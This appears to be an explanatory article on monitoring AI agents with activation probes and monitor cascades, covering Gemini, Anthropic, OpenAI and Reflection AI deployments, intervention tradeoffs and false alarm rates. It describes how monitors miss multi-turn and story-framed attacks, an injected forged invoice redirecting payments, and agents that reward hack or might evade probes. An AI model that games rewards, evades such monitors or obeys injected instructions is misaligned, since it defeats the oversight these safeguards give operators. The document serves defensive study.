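The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, recommends matching the response to the stakes and to whether the action can be reversed. The accounts agent's change to Northfield's record is easy to reverse at turn 3, but the payment at turn 9 may not be. After an alarm at turn 3, the firm could let the agent continue with the other invoices and hold only payments to Northfield until someone has checked by phone. If the call ends before turn 9, a false alarm causes no delay. Stopping the whole task at turn 3 would interrupt more work and leave the attacker's number in the record for next month.

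### When intervening makes things worse

Acting on an accurate prediction of failure doesn't always help. According to Gao, *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) found that a critic, a monitor that predicts failure, can have an AUROC of 0.94 and still reduce an agent's success rate when its alarms trigger interventions.

Interrupting an agent rescues some runs that would have failed and spoils some that would have succeeded. For example, an agent might complete 900 of 1,000 tasks without interruption, while a critic flags 86% of failing runs and 14% of successful ones (consistent with an AUROC of about 0.94). The critic would then flag 86 failing runs and 126 successful ones. If interruption rescues 30% of the flagged failing runs and spoils 40% of the flagged successful ones, the agent gains about 26 completed tasks and loses about 50.

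With the same critic and the same interruption, an agent that completes only 500 tasks would gain 129 and lose 28. So a critic that is equally accurate for both can help a weak agent and harm a strong one. The rates of rescue and spoiling in this example are invented, and a firm can't learn its own rates from recordings of uninterrupted runs. It has to let the alarms interrupt some runs, preferably with simulated tools, and compare them with similar runs left alone.

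The sum also gives every failure equal weight. A firm might accept 50 unfinished invoice runs to prevent one large theft, so a security comparison should weight each outcome by the loss it causes.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Several AI companies now run probes on their own models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes work that led Google DeepMind to use probes in the public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The published tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash and covered its input, which could be a single question, a conversation or a prompt of up to about a million tokens, but not the model's output or an agent's tool calls.

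Long prompts defeat simple probes. If a ten-token request with a score of 5 sits among 9,990 tokens that score 0, the average is 0.005. The chosen design passes each token's hidden state through a small neural network, which produces a value vⱼ and an attention weight αⱼ. It then calculates a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest:

score = maxₜ (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ), with j running from t − 9 to t.

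In the example, one window contains only the harmful request, so the score is 5 however long the rest of the prompt is. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99.1% of attacks in long prompts, while the windowed probe missed 3.0%. Taking a maximum can also cause more false alarms, because every extra window is another chance for one. One design that took the maximum over single tokens flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts.

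The table compares the chosen probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a judge.

| Prompts | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, short | False alarms | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary, long | False alarms | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarms | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Attacks, short | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks, long | Missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that escalate over several turns | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
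| Attacks rewritten as stories | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth of what the judge costs to run, but it misses about twice as many attacks that build up over a conversation. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

The threshold reflects a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. The researchers gave false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, missed attacks 5 and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. A company that cared more about missed attacks would choose a lower threshold for the same probe.

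### Cheap monitors first, costly monitors second

A cascade runs a cheap monitor on everything and a more expensive one only when the first gives an inconclusive score. The Gemini version accepts prompts with probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those with scores above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to a language model. With Flash as the second monitor, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. It did best when it sent Flash about 8% of prompts, and sending more increased the error rate. The uncertainty in these comparisons is large, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

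A cascade can also reduce the base-rate problem. If a second monitor checks the 12,088 alarms from the earlier example and confirms 90% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones, 90 real alarms and about 120 false ones remain. That makes 43% of the alarms correct instead of 0.8%, and the more expensive second monitor examines only 12% of sessions. But it has to achieve that 1% rate on the harmless sessions that the first monitor flagged, which are likely to be the difficult ones. It also can't catch attacks that the first monitor missed.

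Anthropic has also developed cascades. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes could match a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation, and could serve as a first stage. Anthropic tested a later system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), with more than 1,700 hours of attempts to defeat it. No single attack got answers to all eight forbidden test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give, though an attack could still have succeeded on some of them. The test also covered a model's answers to questions, not a long series of tool calls. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had deployed cascades that start with a probe by then.

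OpenAI uses a longer cascade to monitor its models inside the company. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer, followed by a model that reviews the activity, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* includes monitoring as one of several safeguards, along with sandboxes and controls that block actions.

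A monitoring system whose first layer uses little compute can still use a lot overall. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new safety monitoring required about a fifth more compute.

### A probe that follows long agent runs

The most detailed measurements on long agent runs come from *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, by Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI (2026). Their Iris Cyber Probe (ICP) reads the hidden states of the company's Beam model at every token. It looks for users seeking help with cyberattacks and for the agent giving that help.

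ICP takes the 5,120 numbers that enter one of Beam's layers, reduces them to 64 features and passes these to a small recurrent network similar to the one in TRACES. The whole probe has about 350,000 trained parameters. Alfano and colleagues compare its design with those of the other companies' probes.

| Probe | How it treats each token | How it combines tokens | Labels used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
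| Gemini | Small neural network | Attention within windows, then the maximum | One per conversation |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Linear score | Moving average | One per turn |
| OpenAI (Makelov and colleagues, 2026) | Small neural network | Attention over all earlier tokens, with decay | One per turn |
| ICP | Small neural network | Recurrent network | One per chunk |

A chunk is one request, action or explanation. Language models divided the training conversations into more than a million labelled chunks, so ICP could learn to classify a harmful request as harmful and the refusal that follows it as harmless. The median conversation was about 19,000 tokens long and the longest about 221,000.

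The researchers set the threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless validation runs. On 6,282 new runs, ICP then caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a large language model that judged each chunk with the preceding text, caught 72.7%. ICP had an advantage in this comparison because the same labelling process produced its training data and the test answers. On the easier task of detecting whether a run contained any harm, ICP caught 94.1% of harmful runs, Kimi K3 92.6% and a probe without memory 92.7%. The recurrent network therefore helps mostly with locating harm within a run, which matters if the response is to block one step and let the rest of the task continue.

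The false alarm rate depended heavily on the kind of work. At the 5% setting, ICP flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, 6.9% of harmless runs from real deployments and 19.3% of harmless runs in a small set from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. If 1 session in 1,000 in a coding service were harmful, and ICP caught the same share of harmful sessions there as in the main test, about one alarm in seven would be for a harmful session. At the stricter 1% setting, nearly half would be, but ICP would catch only 80% of harmful sessions.

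ICP gives little advance warning. Of 2,828 harmful runs, the first alarm came before the first harmful chunk in 279, during it in 1,586 and after it in 795. The other 168 had no alarm. An alarm during a harmful chunk may still come in time to stop a tool call, because the chunk can also include the reasoning before the call. Some of the 279 early alarms may have been due to chance, since ICP flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless in harmful runs. But when the researchers looked at those chunks, many appeared to contain harm that the labelling had missed.

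They also replayed attacks that had already succeeded against Beam. The share of attack attempts that succeeded without an alarm fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours still had at least one such success. The attacker had no feedback from ICP and so couldn't adapt to it. The study covers users who misuse an agent. It doesn't test whether ICP would notice an agent deceived by a forged invoice, and the researchers leave open how ICP would do against a model that tries to evade it.

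The reported delay depends on the hardware. In a test with 64 simultaneous users and four graphics processors, running ICP on one of those processors reduced output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Dedicating a fifth processor to the probe cut the loss of output to 0.6%, but with 25% more processors, output per processor fell by about 20%. In both arrangements, users received each token only after the probe had scored it.

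### Who can read the hidden states

These companies all control the models they monitor, which the accounts firm can do only if it runs an open model itself. Alfano and colleagues provide instructions for adding ICP to two widely used programs for running models, and they cite cyber monitors that Goodfire, an interpretability company, built for the open model Kimi K3. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes similar real-time probes for detecting agents that cheat on their tasks.

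A firm that uses a hosted model depends on the provider to run the probe, choose the threshold and pass on the alarms. The provider can detect cyberattacks, which are harmful for any customer, but it doesn't know which of Northfield's bank accounts is genuine. Outsiders also struggle to check the provider's monitors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes OpenAI's arrangement for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to evaluate its safeguards and monitoring in a secure environment on its premises. The arrangement gives these four organisations closer access but doesn't extend it to customers in general.

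How much a firm loses by monitoring only text is an empirical question. Gao points out that a model computes its hidden states from its context, so an ideal reader with the same context and unlimited computing could work out everything they contain, but real monitors are far from ideal. At the 5% budget, adding hidden states to a simple text monitor raised its catch rate for high-stakes requests from 37.8% to 64.2%. But adding them to a stronger text monitor did not improve its predictions of whether an AgentDojo agent would obey an injection. The accounts firm should therefore try a text monitor first, even if it could get white-box access.

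### Model updates and stored data

A probe's weights fit one version of one model. After an update, the same property may lie along a different direction, or the scores may shift, making the old threshold wrong. Gao treats this as a separate problem from the ones in the four tests, but the AgentDojo result shows that a change of tasks alone can make a threshold wrong. The firm would have to recalibrate the threshold with new harmless sessions after an update, and perhaps after giving the agent different work. If the probe no longer ranks sessions well, it needs retraining too.

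A company can retrain its monitor after a model update without the old hidden states, which wouldn't fit the new model, by running saved conversations through the new model and collecting new ones. Alfano and colleagues collected their hidden states this way from Beam, using recorded conversations that included some produced by other models. The company must have kept the text of its conversations, which for the accounts firm would include invoices and bank details.

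Storing hidden states as well takes a lot of space. At two bytes per number, one layer of Beam's hidden states for a 19,000-token conversation takes up nearly 200 megabytes. The states are no safer to keep than the text, because natural language autoencoders can turn them into descriptions of what the model was reading. A live monitor can discard each state after scoring it and keep only the scores and alarms. Gao recommends restricting access even to those logs and keeping as little in them as possible.
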